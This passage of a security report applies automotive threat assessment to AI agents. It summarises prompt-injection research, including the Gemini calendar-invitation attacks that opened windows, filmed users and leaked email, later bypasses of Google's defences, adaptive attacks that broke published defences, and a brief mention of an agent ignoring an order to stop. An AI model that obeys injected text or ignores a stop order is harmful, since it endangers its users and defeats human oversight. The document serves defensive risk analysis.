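An attacker can have a high chance of eventual success even when the published success rate is low. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment against Opus 4.5's browser agent with improved safeguards, and reported that 1.4 per cent of all attacks succeeded. The attacker could have succeeded at least once in anywhere from 1.4 per cent of the environments to all of them.

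A measured attack success rate of zero also has a margin of error. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in browser tests of Opus 5, attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate with safeguards could be as high as about 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (roughly 3 divided by 129). At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

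The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. By the same arithmetic, that points to a success rate below 0.05 per cent, but only for attackers like the ones who tried. Willison still advises against production systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

#### Tests from outside the developers

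Independent evidence is scarcer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public indirect injection competition, but the team isn't fully independent, since it includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. According to the summary by Dziemian (2026), 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models without the user noticing, and no model withstood all of them. Participants averaged nearly 600 attempts each, so 100 attempts is a modest assumption for a determined attacker.

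PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on every provider's leading models during long office tasks. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in such results, but its benchmark checks for outcomes such as stolen data, which are closer to a damage scenario than a model following an attacker's instruction is.

### When the attacker uses AI

AI can also change the rating of threats that have nothing to do with an AI component. Suppose a carmaker has analyzed an attack on the unit that connects the car to the mobile network. The attacker buys the same unit and searches its software for an unknown flaw. The analyst originally assumed that this would take an expert up to six months, and now assumes that a proficient person with an AI agent could do it in a week:

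| Factor | Original rating | Attacker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 6 months: 17 | up to 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | specialized: 4 | specialized: 4 |
| Sum and feasibility | 27, very low | 8, high |

For a severe impact, the risk value rises from 2 to 5, even though the car is the same. The new points are illustrative, not measured.

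Nearly all of the change comes from elapsed time. The shorter time alone reduces the sum to 11, which is high feasibility, while the lower expertise alone reduces it only to 24, which is low feasibility. An analyst who re-rates old threats should therefore look hardest for evidence about elapsed time.

The ratings of other old threats hardly change. If the attack also requires confidential knowledge (7) and a difficult window of opportunity (10), the original sum is 44. The same help from AI lowers it to 25, and the feasibility is still very low.

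#### Evidence that finding flaws has become easier

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, concludes that by mid-2025 AI agents could find and confirm flaws in real software without human help. Agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached the same level of autonomy about 10 months later. The delay is about 8 months on security benchmarks, and AISI and the research organisation Epoch AI estimate it at 4 to 7 months. A capability that only a few companies have today may therefore be available to a car thief within a year.

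Public vulnerability records support a lower expertise rating, although few list the tool that the finder used. The number of newly published software vulnerabilities from January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. People or organisations never credited before received 70 per cent of the credits for finding them, up from 51 per cent.

Attacks have not come sooner after disclosure. For flaws that attackers used soon after publication, the median time until the US government listed them as exploited has stayed between 2 and 5 days since 2022. An elapsed time of 2 to 5 days already scores only 1 point, so the rating could not have fallen much. The larger drop in the illustration is for unpublished flaws, and these records don't measure how quickly attackers find those. Lbath and colleagues also cover only the work up to proving that a flaw is real, not what an attacker does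 next. Their review has not yet been peer reviewed.

#### Evidence that results vary

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on flaws with no published solution, in five software environments and with a three-hour limit. A grading program scored each attack from 0 to 1 and gave partial credit, so an average score is not the share of attacks that worked. The average was 0.19 in the hardest environment and 0.60 in the easiest. It varied even more between agents, from 0.04 for one using Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.60 for one using Claude Opus 5.

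A full success within three hours would score 0 for elapsed time, compared with 1 point in the illustration. But a failure after three hours doesn't show what the agent could do in a week. Three agents received crash reports for 209 already published memory flaws and succeeded in 77 to 96 per cent of attacks.

The researchers chose software they knew well, and their sample doesn't represent cars or software in general. But it shows that "an attacker with AI" is too vague to rate. The analyst should record which class of agent the attacker has and how long it can run.

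The same experiments give a reason not to raise the points too quickly after a repair. In 92 of 524 test intervals after the original attack had stopped working, at least one other attack still succeeded.

#### Evidence that access and local knowledge still matter

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 226 sources on AI and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport, and finds that AI lowers the expertise needed for several stages of an attack. The attacker still needs access to the target, a way to check that the attack works, and operational judgement. To move an attack from office computers to industrial equipment, the attacker must also know the equipment's protocols and the particular site.

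In a TARA, the points for elapsed time and expertise fall, while those for the window of opportunity and knowledge of the item mostly stay the same. This supports keeping the feasibility rating of the threat with 44 points at very low. However, Thapa and colleagues searched for sources only up to January 2026, and their synthesis is qualitative, so it can't be used to determine how many points to subtract.

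Knowledge of the item is the weaker of the two barriers. In the lane-keeping attacks by ud din and Ahmed, the version that needed no confidential design data scored 8, compared with 21 for the version that did. The lower-scoring version replaced that data with a standard statistical model, without help from a language model.

The missing design data accounts for only 7 of the 13 points. Subtracting those 7 leaves 14, which is a medium rating. The other 6 come from the shorter time and lower expertise that the simpler method needs, and subtracting them too raises the feasibility to high. An analyst who changes one factor should therefore check the others.

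The attacker still needed access to the car's wiring to record traffic and alter one signal. This requirement scored 4 points, for a moderate window of opportunity. If an analyst rated the window as difficult instead, the total would be 14 and the feasibility medium.

### Adjusting for detection

Ud din and Ahmed propose adjusting for detection by multiplying I × F by E, the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. This usefully separates attacks that look identical in an ordinary risk matrix, but it assumes that somebody or something acts on the alarm. In one simulation, an attack withheld the position signal altogether. A monitor detected it at once, which reduced its risk value to 1, yet the car still left its lane for about a second. E also does not measure the chance that an attack goes undetected, since a single alarm may be enough to catch it.

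For the car's agent, E could be the share of injections that a filter misses. The team would have to measure this share using attackers who know about the filter and adapt to it. Otherwise, the adjustment would lower the risk value based on attacks that no skilled attacker would use.

### Choosing a remedy

The analyst can include the success rate in the calculation by adding a factor for it. A full assessment of Google's Gemini assistant similarly added a factor for user interaction. For injection, the analyst could estimate how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices, then use the probability P over that many attempts.

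The result depends heavily on the number of attempts chosen. If the analyst multiplied I × F by P, as the detection adjustment does with E, an attack with severe impact and high feasibility would have a risk value of 1.1 for one attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success, and 4.5 for 100 independent attempts at the same rate. The value for one attempt is lower than any the standard's matrix gives for a severe impact. It seems safer to record P and n beside the ordinary rating and use them to rank threats with the same risk value.

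Ranges work well for re-rating old threats. The attack on the mobile network unit would get a range of 8 to 27 points, which covers all four feasibility ratings and is therefore of little use to a manager. But an analyst can see from it that the decision depends on what AI can do and that a test is worth paying for. The threat with 25 to 44 points is very low at both ends, so the team doesn't need to examine it further.

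A range may be unnecessary if the carmaker already rates each attack for a follower, meaning someone who repeats a known method. Breier and Hou recommend this for hardware attacks, because cars stay in service for more than a decade and methods become public in that time. A follower might need only a week for the attack on the network unit, which gives 11 points even with an expert's skill. Feasibility is then already high without considering AI. Carmakers that based their ratings on the first attacker's long search will need to correct them the most.

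Breier and Hou also don't count resistance that nobody has demonstrated. For injection, an analyst applying this rule would assume that the model follows the hidden text until a test on the car's own interfaces gives a better figure. The rule is strict, but it prevents analysts from using a developer's benchmark result in place of evidence about the product.

Even a well-tested rating goes out of date, so ratings also need expiry dates. Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the architecture or the assumed attackers change, when a new key or security decision enters the design, or when somebody publishes an attack on the same family of components. For an AI component, a new model version should be another trigger. Ratings for threats that depend on a long search for flaws should also expire on a set date, because a more capable attack agent can appear without any change to the car. Given the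 delays Lbath and colleagues report, six months would be a reasonable first interval.

Adding an expiry date takes the least work and can apply to every rating, because it doesn't change the standard's arithmetic. Adding a factor takes the most work because it requires test data for each model, and the resulting risk value can't be compared with those from an ordinary TARA. It is therefore worth doing mainly for tools that can cause severe harm, such as the one that starts the engine.

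## What did a full assessment of a deployed assistant find?

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) carried out a complete TARA of three deployed Gemini-powered assistants from Google: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. They adapted ISO/SAE 21434 to rate harm to a private user instead of a road user, and tested the attacks on their own accounts. Yair works for the security company SafeBreach.

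### The user and the attacker

The user in the assessment is a private person who asks the assistant to read email, arrange meetings and control appliances at home. The assets fall into four groups: personal data, the applications the assistant can open, the devices it runs on or controls, and the user's "mode and mood". The last group covers where the user is, what a camera would show at that moment, and the user's state of mind. With it, an analyst can record the harm when an assistant insults its user, even if no data has leaked and every device works.

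The attacker needs the victim's email address and a way to send an email or an invitation, but no expertise in machine learning. Example attackers include a burglar who wants a window open, a spouse who wants to know where the user is, and a marketer who wants to sell something. Users can set Google Calendar to accept invitations only from known senders, but Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting. They also point out that a spouse or coworker is a known sender.

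### Fourteen outcomes in five classes

In most of the demonstrations, the attacker put hostile instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title, and the instructions entered its context.

Google had built in some protection against this. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and passes parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home appliances and so on. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent has its own separate context. But the orchestrator receives each agent's output, so the hostile instructions could reach it through the calendar agent's output. In many of the attacks, the harmful action ran only after the user's next ordinary reply, such as "thanks".

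Nassi and colleagues sort the threats into five classes. Short-term context poisoning affects a single session, while long-term memory poisoning changes what the assistant stores for later sessions. In tool misuse, the agent that read the hostile text uses its own tools, for example when the calendar agent deletes an event. In automatic agent invocation, a different agent acts, so hostile text in an invitation can cause another agent to open a window. In automatic app invocation, the assistant opens another app on an Android phone, such as Zoom or the web browser, and the attacker benefits from that app's permissions.

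The assessment counts 14 outcomes as demonstrated but describes experiments for only 11. The other three are phishing, a worm and disinformation. It argues that phishing would work because spam with a link worked, and that a worm could spread because the assistant could leak email. For disinformation, it relies on an earlier demonstration by another researcher, Johann Rehberger. The project page by Nassi and colleagues lists none of these three.

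### How the scoring works

As in the car standard, the impact categories are safety, financial, operational and privacy. Each has five levels here instead of four: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. A threat's overall impact is its highest rating in any category. A financial loss is minor below $100, moderate below $1,000, severe below $10,000 and critical above that. An operational impact is minor if the user can easily reverse it and critical if the user loses a capability, such as access to an account.

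Likelihood replaces attack feasibility. It is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. Five correspond to the standard's factors, and the sixth is user interaction. A higher score means an easier attack, whereas in the standard it means a harder one.

| Factor | Points | Most attacks | Phishing | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | restricted: 0; multiple specialized: 1; specialized: 2; standard: 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
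| Expertise | multiple experts: 0; expert: 1; proficient: 2; layman: 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | about once a year: 0; once a month: 1; frequent: 2; unlimited: 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | how the assistant is built: 0; user's password: 1; user's email address: 2; public: 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | under a year: 0; under a month: 1; under a week: 2; under a day: 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
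| User interaction | extensive: 0; unusual: 1; frequent: 2; none: 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | | 15/6 = 2.50 | 13/6 = 2.17 | 7/6 = 1.17 |

An attack is rated very unlikely if its mean score is below 0.6, unlikely from 0.6, moderately likely from 1.2, likely from 1.8, and very likely from 2.4. Most of the attacks are rated very likely. Phishing is rated only likely because the victim also has to type in a password or card number.

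A matrix then combines likelihood and impact:

| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

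### The results

The last column below gives the residual risk that Nassi and colleagues expect if a developer adopts the defences they propose:

| Class | Outcome | Impact | Risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Offensive or distressing speech | Moderate | High | Low |
| | Spam | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low |
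| Tool misuse | Deleted or added calendar events | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opened windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| | Boiler switched on | Moderate | High | Low |
| | Lights switched on or off | Moderate | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | File downloaded to the phone | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| | User's location found | Moderate | High | Low |
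| | User filmed through Zoom | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| | Meetings leaked | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| | Emails leaked | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| | Worm that spreads by email | Critical | Critical | Medium |

Before mitigation, four of the 14 outcomes are rated critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so 71 per cent are high or above. Nassi and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Their figure matches 11 of 15 table entries, because the table has separate entries for filming the user through two of the products. Without the three outcomes that had no experiment, eight of 11 are high or above, which is also 73 per cent.

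### What the impact ratings depend on

Because 13 of the 14 outcomes have the same likelihood, their ranking depends entirely on impact. Nassi and colleagues set the impact levels themselves and defined several of them using the outcomes they were about to rate. Their example of a severe safety impact is an opened window, and one example of a critical privacy impact is a user filmed in real time. These ratings follow from the definitions, and another team could reasonably define the levels differently.

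The headline figure depends most on the boundary between minor and moderate ratings, because it separates medium risk from high. Switching on a lamp is rated moderate for safety, so it is a high risk. If an analyst rated the lights, the boiler, the offensive speech and the user's location as minor, only six of the 14 outcomes, or 43 per cent, would still be high risk or above.

The risk from the opened window is critical because somebody could photograph the user through it. The danger of burglary is rated only severe, and without the photographs the risk would fall to very high.

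The demonstrations also caused less harm than some of the ratings imply. The email attack leaked the subject line of one message, and the meeting attack leaked the titles of six meetings. A critical rating for email makes sense if an attacker can repeat the attack and obtain passwords or private messages, but the experiment didn't demonstrate this. The critical level includes remotely hijacking the user's car while they are driving, so an analyst who uses the scale for a vehicle may want to add a higher level.

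The impact rating for disinformation is minor in the text but negligible in the table. Using the text's rating would raise the risk from low to medium.

### What the likelihood leaves out

Like the standard's five factors, these six contain no success rate. The assessment doesn't report how many invitations failed before one opened the window.

The mean also gives every factor the same weight. Losing all three points on one factor lowers the mean by 0.5, which is less than the width of a band, so one obstacle can lower the rating by at most one level. For example, an attack that requires knowledge of how the assistant is built but is otherwise as easy as possible scores 15/6 and is still rated very likely. In the standard's example table, an elapsed time of more than six months alone lowers feasibility from high to medium, and a need for strictly confidential knowledge moves an attack most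 of the way from high to medium.

The score leaves out some of the conditions an attack needs to succeed. The window attack affects only people with connected windows, and automatic app invocation affects only people with Android phones. Leaving them out is reasonable when rating the risk to a person who has both, but the ratings don't show how many users are exposed.

The overall finding depends less on the likelihood scores than on the impact scores. If every attack's likelihood total were one point lower, the usual score would be 14/6 = 2.33, which rates as "likely". The four critical risks would drop to very high, but the same ten outcomes would still be rated high or above. The assessment is therefore good evidence that an ordinary attacker could cause serious harm through these assistants in early 2025, but weaker evidence about how often an attempt would succeed.

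### Why the residual ratings are uncertain

The residual ratings assume a combination of five defences:

- Isolation keeps the agents' contexts separate.
- Input and output checks look for offensive words and attempts to call an agent.
- A comparison test runs the request with and without the outside data and asks the user if the results differ.
- A rule on control flow stops outside data from triggering an agent or a memory change without approval.
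- A limit on chaining requires approval before the assistant uses several tools in a row.

Nassi and colleagues arrive at 7/6 by estimating that getting past all five defences would take an AI expert with a cluster of GPUs (the processors used to train and run AI models), detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. They didn't build the combined defences or test them against attackers who adapt.

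The mean of 1.17 is just below the limit of 1.2, so one more point on any factor would change the rating to moderately likely. For example, if the attacker needed a single GPU server instead of a cluster, the mean would rise to 8/6 = 1.33, all six medium risks would become high, and the four low risks would become medium.

The defences may also help less than the estimate assumes. The Gemini assistants already isolated the agents' contexts and let only the orchestrator start an agent, but the attacks still succeeded because the orchestrator received the agents' output. Three of the five defences also involve asking the user for approval. Nassi and colleagues left a countdown with a cancel button out of their calculation because it puts the burden on the user, but approval prompts do the same.

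### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy mitigations. In its reply, which they printed in full, Google says it added more confirmations for sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links, and introduced classifiers that detect hostile instructions in content. It also says it repeated the original attacks with many variations to test the defences, but it gives no success rates. Google calls the attack scenarios "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' video recordings of them.

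Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes two more measures. The software surrounds outside content with reminders that the model should keep to the user's task, and it notifies users when it blocks an attack. According to Nassi and colleagues, Google's measures were either ineffective or not yet in place when the researchers ran their tests.

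The following spring, Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google now simulates attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with each defence switched on and off. These simulations provide the measurement missing from the residual ratings, but Gavish doesn't publish the results.

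### Later tests of the same assistants

Yair tested the new defences and reported the results to Google on 17 August 2025. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes his findings. He found that hostile instructions could also reach the assistant through message notifications, without a malicious app on the phone (The Hacker News, 2026). The old delayed technique failed every time he tried it through this route, so Google's changes had worked against the attack they were designed for. He then developed a new technique that got the assistant to treat an ordinary reply as consent to an action the user didn't know about.

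He achieved almost all of the earlier outcomes again, including control of the windows and filming through Zoom. He also made the assistant invent messages from the user's real contacts, save a false entry in its long-term memory and schedule a task that repeated every day. The original assessment had listed only one outcome for long-term memory, disinformation, and rated it the lowest of the 14 risks. Yair says the team's earlier attempts to change the memory had failed. The impact scale also doesn't measure how long an effect lasts, so it gives no extra weight to a false entry that follows the user's account from phone to tablet to smart speaker.

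On the original scale, an analyst might give the new attack 3 points for equipment, 1 for expertise because Yair is a specialist, 3 for window of opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 0 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction. The mean is 11/6 = 1.83, which rates as likely, so filming the user would again be a very high risk. The attack shows that someone could get past a layered defence by trial and error, without inside knowledge of how it worked. It doesn't disprove the residual rating of medium, because Google's defences differed from the five in the assessment.

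Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that an improved classifier stopped these attacks. Two months later, the security company Miggo published another attack. According to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026), an invitation caused Gemini to summarize the user's private meetings and copy them into a new calendar event. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the hostile text as simple. The original assessment also used calendar invitations and found a similar leak of meetings. Google has since added protection against the new attack too.

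None of these tests gives a success rate for attacks on Google's assistants. The nearest figures come from *LivePI* (2026), which tested five models in a different agent setting. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 29.6 per cent of cases, the highest rate of the five. Attacks by email succeeded in 2 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The six factors would give an email attack the same likelihood whether it succeeded in 2 per cent of cases or 20.

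Tests can underestimate an attack's success rate if the attacker doesn't adapt to the defences. SecurityWeek reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, adapting the attacks to Gemini 2.0's defences raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

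## Which controls reduce the risk, and how is the assessment kept current?

Google's new defences stopped the old attack on Gemini, but Yair then found a new one that worked. A carmaker that adds an agent should expect the same, so it needs some controls that limit the damage after an attacker gets past the model. The standard's four treatment options (avoid, reduce, share, retain) all apply to an AI component, but only the first two change what can happen to people.

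### Leaving a function out

A carmaker can avoid a risk by not giving its AI agent the tool that creates it. If the agent can't start the engine, the analyst can delete the garage scenario for that agent instead of re-rating it. Ordinary code can often do the same job. For example, a timer can warm the car by running the engine once for ten minutes.

Government advice leans towards avoiding the risk. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It wrote the guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

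Separate guidance covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that run critical infrastructure, so a carmaker doesn't have to follow it. But an agent that opens doors is not low-risk, so a carmaker that followed the advice strictly would leave out the unlock tool.

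A carmaker can avoid risks only in the products it ships. If the phone app can start the engine, an owner can still connect an outside AI agent to the app.

### Limits outside the model

A carmaker that keeps the tool can limit it in ordinary code, which applies whatever the model outputs:

| Limit | Example in the car | Rating it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can open only the boot, while parked, during a delivery slot | Impact |
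| Isolation | The part that reads web pages has no tools and passes on only a name, an address and a price | Feasibility |
| Blocking after outside content | Once a stranger's message is in the context, the software refuses unlock calls | Feasibility |
| Limits on frequency | The unlock service accepts three calls a day from the agent | Feasibility, because the attacker gets fewer attempts |
| Reversible actions | The calendar keeps deleted entries for 30 days | Impact |

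Least privilege is the most dependable of these controls because it limits the damage even if an attack succeeds. If it lowers the impact of a theft from moderate to negligible, the risk value falls from 3 to 1, even though the attack feasibility is still high.

Isolation works only if the software also restricts what the isolated part can pass on, as the attacks on Gemini showed.

An attacker can also get around blocking by poisoning the agent's memory, unless the software keeps the label "outside content" on anything the agent stores. Blocking makes the agent less useful, because the owner will have to open the boot for the courier herself.

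Being able to undo an action reduces risk less in a car than in an office. Software can restore a calendar entry, but relocking a car's doors doesn't bring back a laptop stolen while they were unlocked.

CISA also recommends sending data out of a control network instead of giving an AI system standing access to it. For example, a car could send its battery level to the owner's agent every hour, so the agent would not need a login to the car for that task.

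When something goes wrong, ASD's ACSC wants agents to stop and refer the matter to a person, while CISA wants operators to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. The carmaker has to define the safe state separately for each function. For example, doors should stay locked from the outside but still be possible to open from the inside, and an engine should stop if the car is in a garage but not if it is on a motorway.

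Breier and Hou offer a way to decide which control to implement first. In their terms, one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and requires no more of the attacker on any of the five feasibility factors. If a layman could reset the car account's password with the owner's date of birth, that path would dominate an injection that opens the same doors. Defending against the injection would then not lower the risk value until the carmaker had fixed the reset.

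### Measures that rely on a model

A developer can train a model to resist hostile instructions or add a classifier to detect them. Both measures make each attempt less likely to succeed, but the standard's five factors don't include that likelihood, so the feasibility rating may not change.

The hidden text in the car park review scored 3 points. If the model were better trained and the thief needed an expert (6 points) and up to a month of searching (4), the sum would be 10 and the feasibility would still be high. The feasibility would drop to low only if the search took up to six months (17 points), bringing the sum to 23.

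Published tests of such measures often make them look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make models ignore their safety rules, criticises the common practice of testing a defence on a fixed set of old attacks. The researchers instead used attackers, both people and programs, that adapted to each defence, and fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

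*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared defences inside and outside the model. It tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

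The researchers also attacked three commercial models with their default safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all of its secrets but took longer.

The filter's task was easier than checking a car's unlock commands would be. A developer knows which secret the filter has to look for, but nothing in an unlock command shows whether the owner wanted the car unlocked. The result therefore applies to the car only where the carmaker can write an exact rule, such as "boot only, until six o'clock".

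Training is still worthwhile. If a model follows one hidden instruction in 500 instead of one in 20, a review containing such an instruction opens one twenty-fifth as many cars across a large fleet. The analyst can record that gain beside the rating, but a severe harm needs at least one limit that doesn't depend on the model.

### Asking the owner to confirm

A confirmation request relies on a person instead of a model. ASD's ACSC recommends mandatory human approval at decision points, and CISA recommends limiting AI control of equipment without a human in the loop. Neither agency gives figures for how often people notice a bad request. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

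Yair's later attack on Gemini exposed a different weakness, because the system relied on the model's judgement that the user had agreed. A carmaker can prevent this by having ordinary code show the request and wait for the user to press a button. The code should take the wording from the tool call itself ("Unlock all doors, car parked in Mill Street"), not from the model's summary.

Even an attentive owner gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If she rejects nine bad requests out of ten and each decision is independent, an attacker who triggers ten requests has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice the chance could be lower if she becomes suspicious after the third request, or higher if she stops reading them.

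The guidance gives no rate, so a carmaker would have to measure one, for example by mixing staged requests into a trial with volunteers. Until then, the cautious choice is to set the rating as if there were no prompt. The carmaker should also reserve prompts for a few serious actions, so that owners don't get used to approving them.

### A guard that checks each action

A more ambitious control inspects everything an agent is about to do. Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, describe such a guard for cars. Their system consists of several agents that search a vehicle's source code, logs and network layout for security flaws, choose a response and carry it out. Before each step, the guard makes four checks in ordinary code:

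- The agent's objective is on a list of permitted objectives.
- The type of action fits that objective, according to a fixed table.
- Every input that led to the action came from an authenticated source.
- The action writes only to trusted destinations.

A separate language model judges whether the action serves the objective. It can block an action that passes the fixed checks, but it can't approve one that fails them. An attacker who deceives this model is therefore still limited to actions that the fixed checks allow.

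The check on sources would stop the courier's trick, because his message doesn't come from an authenticated source. It would also stop the agent from opening the boot when he writes that he has arrived, even though the owner asked it to. To support that request, a carmaker would have to let outside content trigger a few narrow actions, and the analyst would have to rate each exception as an attack path.

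Petrovic and colleagues protect the system's memory by signing every entry and recording which component wrote it. This prevents an intruder from altering the memory directly. But if a genuine component stores a false statement from a message, that entry also has a valid signature.

After a refusal, the system plans again and chooses a stronger response. That may suit a system that fights intruders, but repeated attempts caused the harm in the garage, so the car's agent should stop after a refusal and tell the owner.

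The published results cover the search for flaws, not the guard. Petrovic and colleagues wrote nine software modules modelled on real control units and put 47 flaws into them. Fixed rules found 16 (34 per cent), and adding the language model GPT-4o raised this to about 33 (70 per cent). The team found no false alarms in two clean files, but didn't count unexpected findings in the flawed modules as errors.

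They don't report how often the guard blocked harmful actions or how often it blocked useful ones, and they leave tests with adaptive attackers for later. They argue that an attacker who deceives one of the scanning agents still can't cause an unsafe action. That is true by design for any action the fixed checks exclude. For actions the checks allow, the only remaining barrier is the second model, which nobody has tested against an attacker.

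### Components that the owner adds

A carmaker can't build controls into an agent that the owner installs, but it can control its own side of the connection. Its most useful control is a permission interface that lets the owner grant each connected program separate rights, such as reading the battery level or opening the boot, each with an expiry date. Without this interface, an owner who only wants battery warnings has to hand over a password that gives access to everything.

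The server should check these rights on every request. ASD's ACSC describes a fictional customer-support agent whose operator checked permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later took over one of its components could reach sensitive account functions because the agent kept using the old approvals.

Safe defaults matter because many owners never change a setting. A newly connected program could start with read access only, and the owner would have to switch on unlocking separately in the carmaker's app. The program must not be able to switch it on for her. ASD's ACSC likewise recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

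Each agent also needs its own account. ASD's ACSC recommends giving every agent a distinct identity with its own keys, and CISA wants logs to distinguish an AI system from users and from other machines. The carmaker's server could then tell the agent's requests from the owner's and refuse the agent some actions that it allows the owner. If the agent couldn't edit the log, the log would show after a theft which of them had opened the car.

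In a notice of 24 July 2026, ASD (2026) adds live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to stop an agent. For the car, that could mean an alert when an agent unlocks the doors at three in the morning, and a button that cuts off the agent's access at the server. The button would work even if the agent ignored an order to stop, as the agent in Summer Yue's mailbox did.

Narrow permissions lower the impact, and expiry dates can shorten the window of opportunity. Logs don't change either rating, but they provide evidence for the next revision of the assessment.

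An owner can bypass these controls by giving the agent her own password, and she is more likely to do so if the permission interface is awkward or lacks a function she wants. The carmaker can ask her to confirm on her phone when a new device logs in, but an agent running on the same phone may be able to confirm the login itself.

### Sharing and retaining what is left

A carmaker can share part of the remaining risk with the company that supplies the model. CISA lists terms that operators of industrial equipment should ask for:

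- The supplier describes the AI functions in the product and where the models run.
- It explains how it uses the customer's data.
- It reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- The customer can switch AI features off under agreed conditions.

The reporting term is broader than the usual duty to disclose vulnerabilities because it would also cover the garage case, in which there may be no vulnerability.

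A contract settles who investigates and who pays. It doesn't change how badly the family is hurt or how easily the harm happens, so the risk value should stay the same.

If the carmaker retains a risk, its cybersecurity claim should state the assumption behind the decision and explain how somebody will notice if that assumption fails. For example, the claim could read, "We retain the risk that a hostile message opens the boot during a delivery slot. We assume that the unlock service rejects all other doors and times. A monthly test checks this, and we will reopen the decision if even one call outside the slot succeeds."

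The evidence that a countermeasure works also matters. Writing about hardware attacks, Breier and Hou give no credit for a countermeasure that is only described. They accept a summary of an evaluation for moderate risks that spread beyond one vehicle. They require test results that the analyst can review if the impact is major or severe and the attack can spread to other vehicles. By that rule, a countermeasure against a severe injection attack would need such test results, because text that works on one car may work on every car with the same model.

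### When to reopen the analysis

At least six kinds of event should reopen the analysis:

| Event | What the analyst checks first | Rating most likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Success rates in the carmaker's own attack tests | Feasibility |
| New tool | Combinations with existing tools, and every item the tool reaches | Impact |
| New data source | Who can write to it | Feasibility |
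| Wider permissions | The worst action the agent can now take | Impact |
| Published attack | Whether the same path exists in this car | Feasibility |
| Incident | Whether the analysis contained the path and the damage | Either |

The carmaker doesn't automatically know about changes the owner makes. The permission interface also shows how many cars have a connected agent and which rights the owners have granted. If unlocking was rare at launch but half of all owners have since allowed it, the original assumptions need to be reviewed.

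ISO/SAE 21434 provides little guidance on revising the assessment. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, point out that the standard covers updating threat scenarios only in a side note and has no instructions for updating the other results. The team, from Chalmers University of Technology and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, drew on its own industry projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies.

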